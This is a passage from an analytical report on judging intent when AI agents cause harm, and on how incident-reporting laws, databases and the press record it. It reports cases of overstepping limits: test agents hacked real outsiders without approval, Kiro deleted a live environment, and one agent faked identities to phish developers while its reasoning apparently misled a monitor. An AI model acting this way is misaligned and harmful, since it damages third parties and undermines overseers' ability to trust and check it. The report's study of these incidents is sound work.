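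Mythos 5 best fits the description of recklessness, because it carried on as signs that the situation was real grew stronger, and drifted back after reminders. Opus 4.7 shows that recklessness and unclear scoping can occur together. Its prompt didn't define the scope, and a notice forbidding access removed most or all of the harmful activity, so better instructions would probably have prevented much of the damage. But the model knew it was handling real people's data, and it questioned who owned the site or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of re-runs.

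The legal grades can describe each element of this case separately. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If it was aware of a risk that large during the attack, it was reckless about lacking permission. If it considered the possibility only when asked, negligence is the better comparison. Anthropic calls the attack reckless, but the evidence doesn't show whether the model was aware of the risk at the time.

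Giving other models the same unclear instructions helps show how much of the behaviour comes from the agent and how much from the prompt. Anthropic put several models at the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, and graded their next step. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of re-runs, Opus 5 in just under half and Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Unclear instructions don't make an attack inevitable, although some of those models may have lacked the skill to attempt one.

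An agent's reasons for holding back also matter. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer. When they did not go through with an attack, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its stated reasons suggest it might have if the attack had been easier. The newest Claude models did well, but this may be because they suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment.

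The early version of Opus 4.6 had the best excuse, because it tried eight times to abandon its impossible task and a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. Even so, only about 1% of its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the machines it went on to attack belonged to unrelated outsiders, and none of it addressed whether the attack was authorised. Anthropic has examined this incident only briefly, but the faulty command explains only why the agent kept working. It doesn't explain why the agent failed to ask whose machines it was entering.

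## How incident reporting schemes record intent

Few incidents get the months of analysis that followed the 2026 break-ins. Most reach regulators and researchers as a form that a company fills in or a database entry based on news stories. Some schemes never mention intent, and others use "intended" to refer to what the company wanted its product to do.

### What the laws ask for

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires reports for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure (Article 73), and for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk (Article 55).

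The Act defines a serious incident by its result. An "incident or malfunctioning" must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) doesn't require anyone to have meant the harm. It explains that a system malfunctions when it doesn't perform "as intended" or falls short of what its provider, the company that developed it, promised in the technical documentation. "As intended" refers to the provider's intention. An agent that skillfully pursued a harmful goal would still be malfunctioning, because the provider had intended something else.

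The guidance also has a counterfactual test for causation. A malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The formal tests of intent apply a similar test to the agent's reasons, which the guidance does not cover.

Providers of high-risk systems don't have to report yet. When the Commission published the guidance and a draft form for consultation in September 2025, it expected the duty to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it in July 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft. It gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Commission's AI Office will receive the reports when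 one company makes both the system and its underlying model.

The duty for general-purpose models already applies, and companies can meet it by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviours that serve a goal by evading oversight. The first part of this definition does not require false statements to be deliberate. An agent could meet it by repeatedly telling engineers that their backups were safe when they were not, even if it had no information to the contrary.

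California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring a judgment about a model's aims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. "To subvert" describes a purpose, so a company has to decide what the deception was for. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Mythos 5's invention of reviewers would not qualify, because it deceived an outsider, not its developer.

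SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. These crimes depend on a state of mind. Taking someone's property is usually theft only if the taker means to keep it, so whoever applies the definition has to imagine a person doing the same thing and decide what that person would have intended. The required report is short and includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

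New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that brought it close to California's law but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. The version the legislature passed that June had instead covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits side effects badly. The engineer in the disk-space example told the agent to free space, so in one sense he requested the deletion, but he never asked it to destroy the backups.

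### Databases that label intent

The OECD's voluntary common reporting framework builds on a definition of an incident that covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. This definition includes both deliberate misuse and accidental failure. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is called a "hazard".

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories, accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Volunteers and researchers add labels from several classification schemes. An early scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorted incidents into accidents, "deliberate or expected" harms and unclear cases. A later version records human intent, specifically whether people designed or deployed the system to do harm.

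The incident database has also borrowed categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks, rather than incidents, that researchers gathered from published work. One category records whether a human or an AI mainly caused the risk. Another records intent, which is "intentional" if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, "unintentional" if it was unexpected, and "other" if the source doesn't make this clear.

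"Expected" is a much weaker requirement than "aimed at", and is closer to "knowingly" in the *Model Penal Code* than to "purposely". If the disk-space agent knowingly deleted the backups, but only to free space, the MIT category would make the loss intentional. The answer to the later Georgetown question would be "no", because nobody built the agent to destroy backups. The same incident could therefore have opposite labels in the same database, even if both coders followed their instructions.

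### The disk-space example on two forms

The deletion would probably not require a report under the AI Act, because an ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system. It could require one if the agent were part of a high-risk system at a water company and the lost records disrupted the supply. The guidance counts the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore as a sign that a disruption is irreversible. The provider would then have two days from learning of the incident to send at least an incomplete report.

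The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has no field for intent. It requires a description of "what went wrong with the system", the effects and the "likely causality", and a final report must add the provider's view of the root causes. The first item is difficult to complete because an agent may cause harm without a clear system fault. If an agent recorded a warning about a folder and went ahead with its task anyway, the provider can plausibly report a fault in the system. But if an engineer never defined the task's scope, the provider might write that nothing went wrong with the system.

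That choice could decide whether the incident is reportable. The guidance excludes harm due to "unexpected errors" by users, and the form lets a provider close a case as non-reportable and give a reason. The provider could cite the vague instruction as the engineer's mistake. But the agent may also have overlooked a warning, and two days after the discovery nobody may know whether it did. The provider doesn't have to settle the matter at once, because the form lets it mark a report as initial and describe further investigations.

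The MIT categories involve a more direct choice. The table applies them to the four versions of the story.

| Version | Intent label | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted the backups gone | Intentional | AI |
| It knew what the folder held and wanted only space | Intentional | AI |
| It saw signs of risk and did not check | Depends on whether it expected the loss | AI, or the engineer |
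| It had no sign that the folder mattered, and nobody had defined the scope | Unintentional | The engineer, or the AI |

The first two versions get the same label, although the difference between them matters most for judging whether the agent has a harmful aim. The coder can't firmly label the third without evidence of what the agent had registered, which a news story is unlikely to include. In the last two, the coder has to pick a main cause even if the harm needed both a vague instruction and an agent that didn't ask about it. The coder can choose "Other" in both categories, and that would often be accurate.

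### How a report could lean towards intent

Nobody appears to have studied whether the people who write or code incident reports judge intent the way participants in vignette experiments do. The experiments give reasons to expect some bias, but this is an inference.

Reporting schemes collect harms, so a coder sees the agent that deleted the backups but not the one that deleted hidden malware for the same reason. Knobe could detect that people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones because he compared a harmful version of the chairman's story with a helpful one. A database of harms doesn't allow that comparison, so its coders could share the asymmetry without the records showing it. The effect could also be small, because some experiments found no asymmetry for robots.

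Wording that implies a mental state can change how readers rate intent. For example, "the agent ignored the folder's name" and "the agent did not open the folder" might describe the same log, but the first implies that the agent noticed the name. If a coder works only from a summary, the intent rating may reflect the summary writer's choice of verb.

First accounts also come before most of the evidence. Under the EU's code, a company must send an initial report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The initial report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The company can leave the root cause analysis, which includes the model's inputs and outputs, for later updates or the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. So a regulator may learn how bad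 the damage was weeks before it sees what anyone told the model. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first account of the break-ins, even though it had the full records throughout.

Readers at least need to know which account is the early one. The draft form for high-risk systems has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, suggests that the separate form for general-purpose models has no clear field for this.

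A provider that fears a lawsuit, on the other hand, may prefer to report a "malfunction" or "user error" rather than suggest that its agent knew about the danger. The code's recitals, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

### Causes without blame

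Aviation has long treated the cause of a crash and the fault for it as separate questions. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. Courts and regulators can still pursue blame, but in separate proceedings. A standard accident report also sets out the facts before the analysis and conclusions, so a reader can accept the facts without accepting the rest.

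Investigators can describe what a pilot did without determining why. When EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's movements of the controls but wrote that they had not determined his reasons. After the Germanwings crash of 2015, French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately. He had locked the captain out and set the aircraft to descend, and on the previous flight he had briefly selected the same dangerously low altitude several times. The reports differed on intent because the investigators had different evidence, but both kept the pilot's actions separate from the explanation for them.

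For an AI agent, the same approach would mean separate entries for different kinds of evidence.

| Entry | In the disk-space example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent was told | To free some space, with no list of protected folders | Whether the scope was clear |
| What it could observe | A folder name containing "nightly" and a file dated that morning | Whether there was a warning to notice |
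| What it wrote | Any reasoning about the folder, and its message reporting success | Whether it registered the warning, if its reasoning is reliable |
| What it did | Listed the largest folders, deleted one and checked the disk | Whether it looked for other copies or hid anything |
| What changed its behaviour | Results of re-runs with the folder labelled "only backups" | Whether knowing would have stopped it |

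The last entry would usually be blank in a first report, which would let readers see that nobody had yet tested the explanation. Any later judgment that the agent had been reckless could go in its own dated section, with the entries it was based on.

The EU's code already covers much of this. Its nine items include the chain of events, the inputs, the outputs and any failed safeguards, but not the results of re-runs. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives changes to log files as an example. Preserving the original system and its log lets investigators re-run the agent, which air investigators can't do with a pilot.

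The comparison is weak on independence, because a government body usually investigates a plane crash, while the AI Act leaves the first investigation to the company that made the system. Separate entries would make a self-serving account easier to check, but the company would still choose which parts of the log to include.

### Whether leaving out intent hides a pattern

A critic could reply that neutral entries would hide the most important information. The draft guidance lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but the phrase could describe either a crashed program or an agent that lied to a reviewer. If 30 companies each reported a lie in those words, a regulator might see 30 unrelated faults. California's lawmakers presumably included a category for deceptive models because they wanted to learn of such behaviour before it did enormous damage.

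The objection to vague labels is sound, but the answer is to describe behaviour more exactly. A form could record whether the agent made a false statement to a person, tried again after someone refused it access, or continued after writing that outsiders might be hurt. Regulators could count these behaviours across companies without accepting anyone's verdict on intent. If agents from one developer kept using invented names to get past reviewers, the pattern would be clearer in these counts than under the label "intentional", which coders apply inconsistently. Suspicions of intent could also be reported separately, as in aviation, where investigators who suspect sabotage must alert the security authorities and don't have to prove it first.

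An incident reporting scheme that only covers behaviour after it causes harm will miss many cases. OpenAI filed an EU report after AI agents hijacked a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and no measurable harm had come to light. There is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that has no concrete consequence. The EU's code covers near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident that they seem connected to.

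Reporting duties may also not cover incidents involving unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that in July 2026, during an internal test, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. TNW notes that the EU duty applies once a company has put a model on the market, and that OpenAI mainly blamed a research model it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable anyway, but that future ones may not be. These gaps in coverage probably matter more for finding patterns of misbehaviour than whether the form has a box for intent.

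### Language models that sort incidents

The incident database marks its MIT labels as machine-classified, so software may be labeling harms as intentional or unintentional. If language models show the same side-effect asymmetry as people, their labels could reproduce it across thousands of records.

The nearest evidence comes from *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human participants in 12 well-known experiments with language models. One was Knobe's, including both the chairman and lieutenant scenarios. The study asked the models the original questions and analysed their answers with the original statistics.

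The main score measures whether the models' data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The researchers turn each set of data into a probability that the effect is real, *h* for the humans and *a* for the models. In its simplest form, the score is:

agreement = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

If an effect is practically certain given the human data but has even odds given the models' data, agreement is 0.5. The full version also gives a score near zero when the models show the opposite effect.

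On Knobe's stories, agreement averaged 0.968 across four models, so the models reproduced the asymmetry. This was unusually high, as the average over all 12 studies and 10 models was 0.397. The models might have remembered a famous result, so Liu and colleagues reworded the stories, which lowered the score to 0.924, and separately replaced specific names with generic descriptions, which lowered it to 0.916. They also asked two models to identify the source. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in every run and GPT OSS 120b in only 5%, yet their agreement scores were 0.998 and 0.997. Recognising the experiment evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement, but the models could still have picked up the pattern from how people write about blame in general.

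A model can score high even if its gap differs in size from the human one. For example, a model that labeled every harm intentional and no help intentional would still show the effect. Across the whole benchmark, the models matched the sizes of human effects poorly. The best model scored 0.265 on a measure where a perfect human replication would score about 0.93.

These were also simulated participants judging a chairman and a lieutenant, with no definition of "intentionally" to follow. A model that sorts incidents usually has one. The MIT definition depends on what was expected, not on whether the result was bad, so a model that followed it strictly would label the chairman's harm and his help the same way. Researchers could easily test whether models do follow it by giving a classifier pairs of incident records that differ only in whether the deleted folder held backups or malware, then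 comparing the labels with and without the definition. They would have to write the malware versions themselves, since the databases don't contain any.

Such a classifier could also make the opposite mistake if it reads an agent's own explanation and accepts it, whatever the harm. Anthropic's automated monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims that nothing was real. The pairs of records should therefore include versions with and without the agent's reasoning.

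## Press coverage and public opinion after AI agents cause harm

Most people learn what an AI agent did from news stories. A report that a model "went rogue" suggests a view of its intent before readers have seen any evidence.

### Five accounts of the British incident

When UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents had attacked outsiders during its July tests, it wrote that people should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". In its post, it called the agents' actions "unsanctioned", didn't use the word "rogue", and said it wasn't yet certain "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

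Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* counted 19 instances in which an agent "went rogue". Dunton (2026) wrote of "rogue AI agents" in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and the summary under the headline attributed "went rogue" to the institute. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* did not use the word "rogue".

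| Account | Words for the behaviour | Did it mention the doubt about what the agent believed? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | "unsanctioned" | Yes |
| Axios | "hacking", "unsanctioned actions" | Yes, quoting the institute |
| Engadget | "hacking spree", "went rogue" | Yes, near the end |
| The Record | "decided on its own" | No |
| Dunton | "went rogue", "rogue AI agents" | No |

Both reports that left out the doubt still quoted the request for caution and nuance, but their readers couldn't tell that the caution was partly about the agent's state of mind.

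"Rogue" suggests that an agent turned against its instructions, but the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It said such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably without a rule for every case. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody had approved the action, so it fits both an agent that ignored a limit and one that was never given one. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) used similarly mild terms in its headline and summary, which referred to "unauthorized actions".

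Smaller changes in wording also made the agent seem more determined. Engadget wrote that the agent adopted a new identity after a reviewer rejected its code, but in its post, the institute wrote only that the agent considered doing so. Engadget also wrote that the agent "went straight to choosing the harmful way" in the runs where it attacked despite having workable instructions, which suggests a preference for harm that the institute had not reported.

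The Record reported that Mythos 5 "decided on its own" to attack the software project in the British test, but that it "mistakenly believed" it was within its limits in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic later withdrew its confidence in the second explanation. The article also included evidence about intent that the other reports lacked. A smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning briefly refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with social engineering. The institute took this as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive.

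The institute, like the journalists, used mentalistic language. In the same post, it went from describing "potentially deceptive behaviours" to stating without qualification that "deception emerged". Stories that left out the doubt were not necessarily too harsh, given how Mythos 5 behaved in the institute's later re-runs, but nobody had those results in early August.

The experiments on mentalistic description did not compare "went rogue" with "unsanctioned", so the size of any effect on news readers is unknown.

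### The Amazon outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, modify a system, and that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire covers the story and Amazon's reply in detail.

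Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The two accounts differ mainly in which facts they treat as important.

| | Financial Times report | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Kiro chose the deletion to fix a problem | It doesn't discuss why Kiro chose the deletion |
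| Permissions | Engineers let the tool work without human intervention | A staff member had broader access than expected |
| Responsibility | The tool made the choice, but a senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" | The fault lay in the access settings, not in the AI |

If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro used the deletion as a means to its goal, and the interruption was a side effect. Neither account shows whether Kiro had any sign that the service would go down. The employee's word "foreseeable" seems to refer to what people at Amazon should have expected, so it would be a criticism of them rather than evidence about the agent.

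Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A person with the same access probably could have deleted the environment too, but wouldn't necessarily have done so. The deletion depended on Kiro's choice as well as its access settings. Amazon now requires a second person to review changes to live systems, which addresses both. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools previously had an operator's permissions with no such review.

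Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the problem was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon did not say in its published statement whether anyone had approved the deletion. If an engineer read and approved the proposal, "user error" fairly describes at least part of what happened. If the settings let Kiro proceed without asking, the agent's own judgment mattered more.

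"User" is also an unusual word here, because Amazon built the tool, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions. Blaming the user still places the fault within the company, but it protects a product that Amazon sells. It also draws attention to one employee rather than to management, which, according to Engadget, had set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro weekly. These accounts don't show that the target contributed to the outage.

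Headlines turned the dispute into a finding for one side or the other:

- CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* presented a denial as confirmation.
- Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* treated the AI's role as settled and Amazon's explanation as an excuse.
- Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* attributed the claim, but then wrote of "misbehaving AI agents".
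- Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, had the label "Internal Saboteur" above the headline, although a saboteur means to do damage and a blunderer doesn't.

Reuters also used the word "decided" for Kiro's choice, but attributed it to the Financial Times and followed it with Amazon's reply.

Amazon called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company was affected.

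A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". That description makes sense only if an AI tool counts as a cause when it acts, but not when a person follows its bad advice.

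### Blame as a sign of what failed

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that institutions should study public blame of AI instead of dismissing it. They say an AI system can't be morally responsible because it lacks the capacity for intention, moral understanding and making amends, but that people who blame it may still have noticed a real failure. They sort such complaints into three kinds.

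| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "the system just did it" | Designers did not make the system understandable |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | An institution gave the system too much authority |
| Condemnation | "it should never allow that to happen" | The system's design or use broke a shared moral or safety standard |

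They link the first kind to failures in transparency and safeguards, for which designers may be liable, and the second to the deploying organisation relying too heavily on the system. Condemnation can involve several forms of liability at once.

The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide for human reviewers, who made every decision. A patient's complaint that nobody could overrule the algorithm would not show which side is right, but it would give investigators a reason to check how often reviewers departed from its recommendations. If the allegations are true,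 the company's state of mind matters most, because it kept using a tool it knew was unreliable.

The proposal is more useful for choosing what to investigate than for finding the cause, because people can only react to what they have heard. Someone who reads that a model "went rogue" may condemn the model, while someone who reads that an engineer misconfigured its access may blame the engineer for the same outage. Killoran and Park themselves give "AI coding agents causing infrastructure outages" as an example of harm and cite the Tom's Hardware story, but they don't mention that Amazon disputes this explanation.

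Their article is an opinion piece. They built the categories from earlier research and didn't test whether a type of complaint predicts a type of failure. Researchers could test this by sorting public comments from the first days after an incident and comparing them with what investigators later found. Comments on the July break-ins would be a good place to start because the investigations were unusually detailed.

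### Whether blaming the machine protects people

Killoran and Park respond to the view that blaming a machine is scapegoating, which means moving blame onto a less powerful or less guilty target to protect someone else. They agree that this is a danger, since an institution can say that "the algorithm made the decision" and avoid questions about who chose the algorithm, trained it or let it overrule staff. But they object to calling the public's reaction irrational, because that gives institutions no way to learn from it.

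Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, more directly defend blaming the machine. They assume that many AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they have states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on them. They then ask which useful purposes blame would still serve if its target were an AI system.

Altehenger and Menges give the example of a self-driving car that puts quick journeys ahead of pedestrians' safety. Blame can't serve as retribution because it won't make the car suffer, but they don't consider retribution valuable anyway. Pedestrians can still use blame to protest against the danger, show that they care about one another's safety and start a discussion about what such cars should prioritise. The car doesn't need to understand any of this, just as people can usefully condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Blame could also change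 the car's behaviour if engineers or a learning system treated it as feedback, and passengers could respond by relying on the car less.

Blaming someone who isn't at fault is normally unfair because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges argue that this concern largely disappears with current AI systems, which blame probably can't harm. They accept that blaming the machine might let a designer or company escape attention, but offer three replies. Other considerations can outweigh the reason for blaming an AI system, so sometimes people should blame only the company. In other cases, nobody else may be at fault. People may also need to respond immediately, for instance to support a victim, when the real culprit isn't available.

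The last reply is less convincing for software agents. Someone reading about the Amazon outage can blame Amazon as easily as Kiro, and a protest aimed at the company is more likely to lead to change. Users can stop relying on a faulty tool without blaming it, as they would with a broken drill.

A better reason to consider the agent's own role is that models differed in how often they held back under the same vague instructions. But one can recognise that difference without thinking that a model deserves blame. In a companion paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further and argue that AI systems can be blameworthy for behaviour that expresses their "quality of will", roughly what they care about.

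The experiments on shared blame gave only mixed evidence that machines shield people from blame. Amazon blamed human error and defended the machine, which is the opposite of what the scapegoating view warns about. Whether a company blames a person or the AI may depend on whether it sells the AI.

### What people tolerate and fear

An early survey suggests that people accept small side effects fairly readily. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, analysed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. They recruited the participants, all over 30, through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

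| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| The robot sprays water on a wall while cleaning the floor | 77% |
| The car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 88% |
| The car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

About half of respondents said such side effects wouldn't affect their trust in the system. Another 34% in the robot case and 43% in the car case said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. About 74% would put down a protective sheet to prevent damage from the robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. Putting down the sheet is like protecting a backup folder before letting an agent clean a disk.

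The survey covered only harms that didn't threaten safety, so its results are weak evidence about how people would react to deleted backups or deceived programmers. The survey also didn't vary whether the machine knew about the side effect, so it can't show whether people would be less tolerant of a robot that noticed the wet wall and carried on.

Polls from 2026 show much broader worries about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in 10 American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in 10 respondents would let AI make unsupervised final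 decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about this threat, and that worry is about human intent. Those concerned about survival could have been imagining a hostile machine, a reckless one or a careless company.

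A search for 2026 polls found none on whether an AI agent had meant the harm it caused, and none on AI acting against instructions. General worry about AI doesn't show how people judge intent, because someone might strongly support human control precisely because they think agents cause damage without meaning to. A useful poll would describe the same incident to all respondents, using "went rogue" for half and "took unsanctioned action" for the rest. Respondents would then say whether the agent wanted the harm, knew it was likely, missed the warning signs or had never been told its limits.
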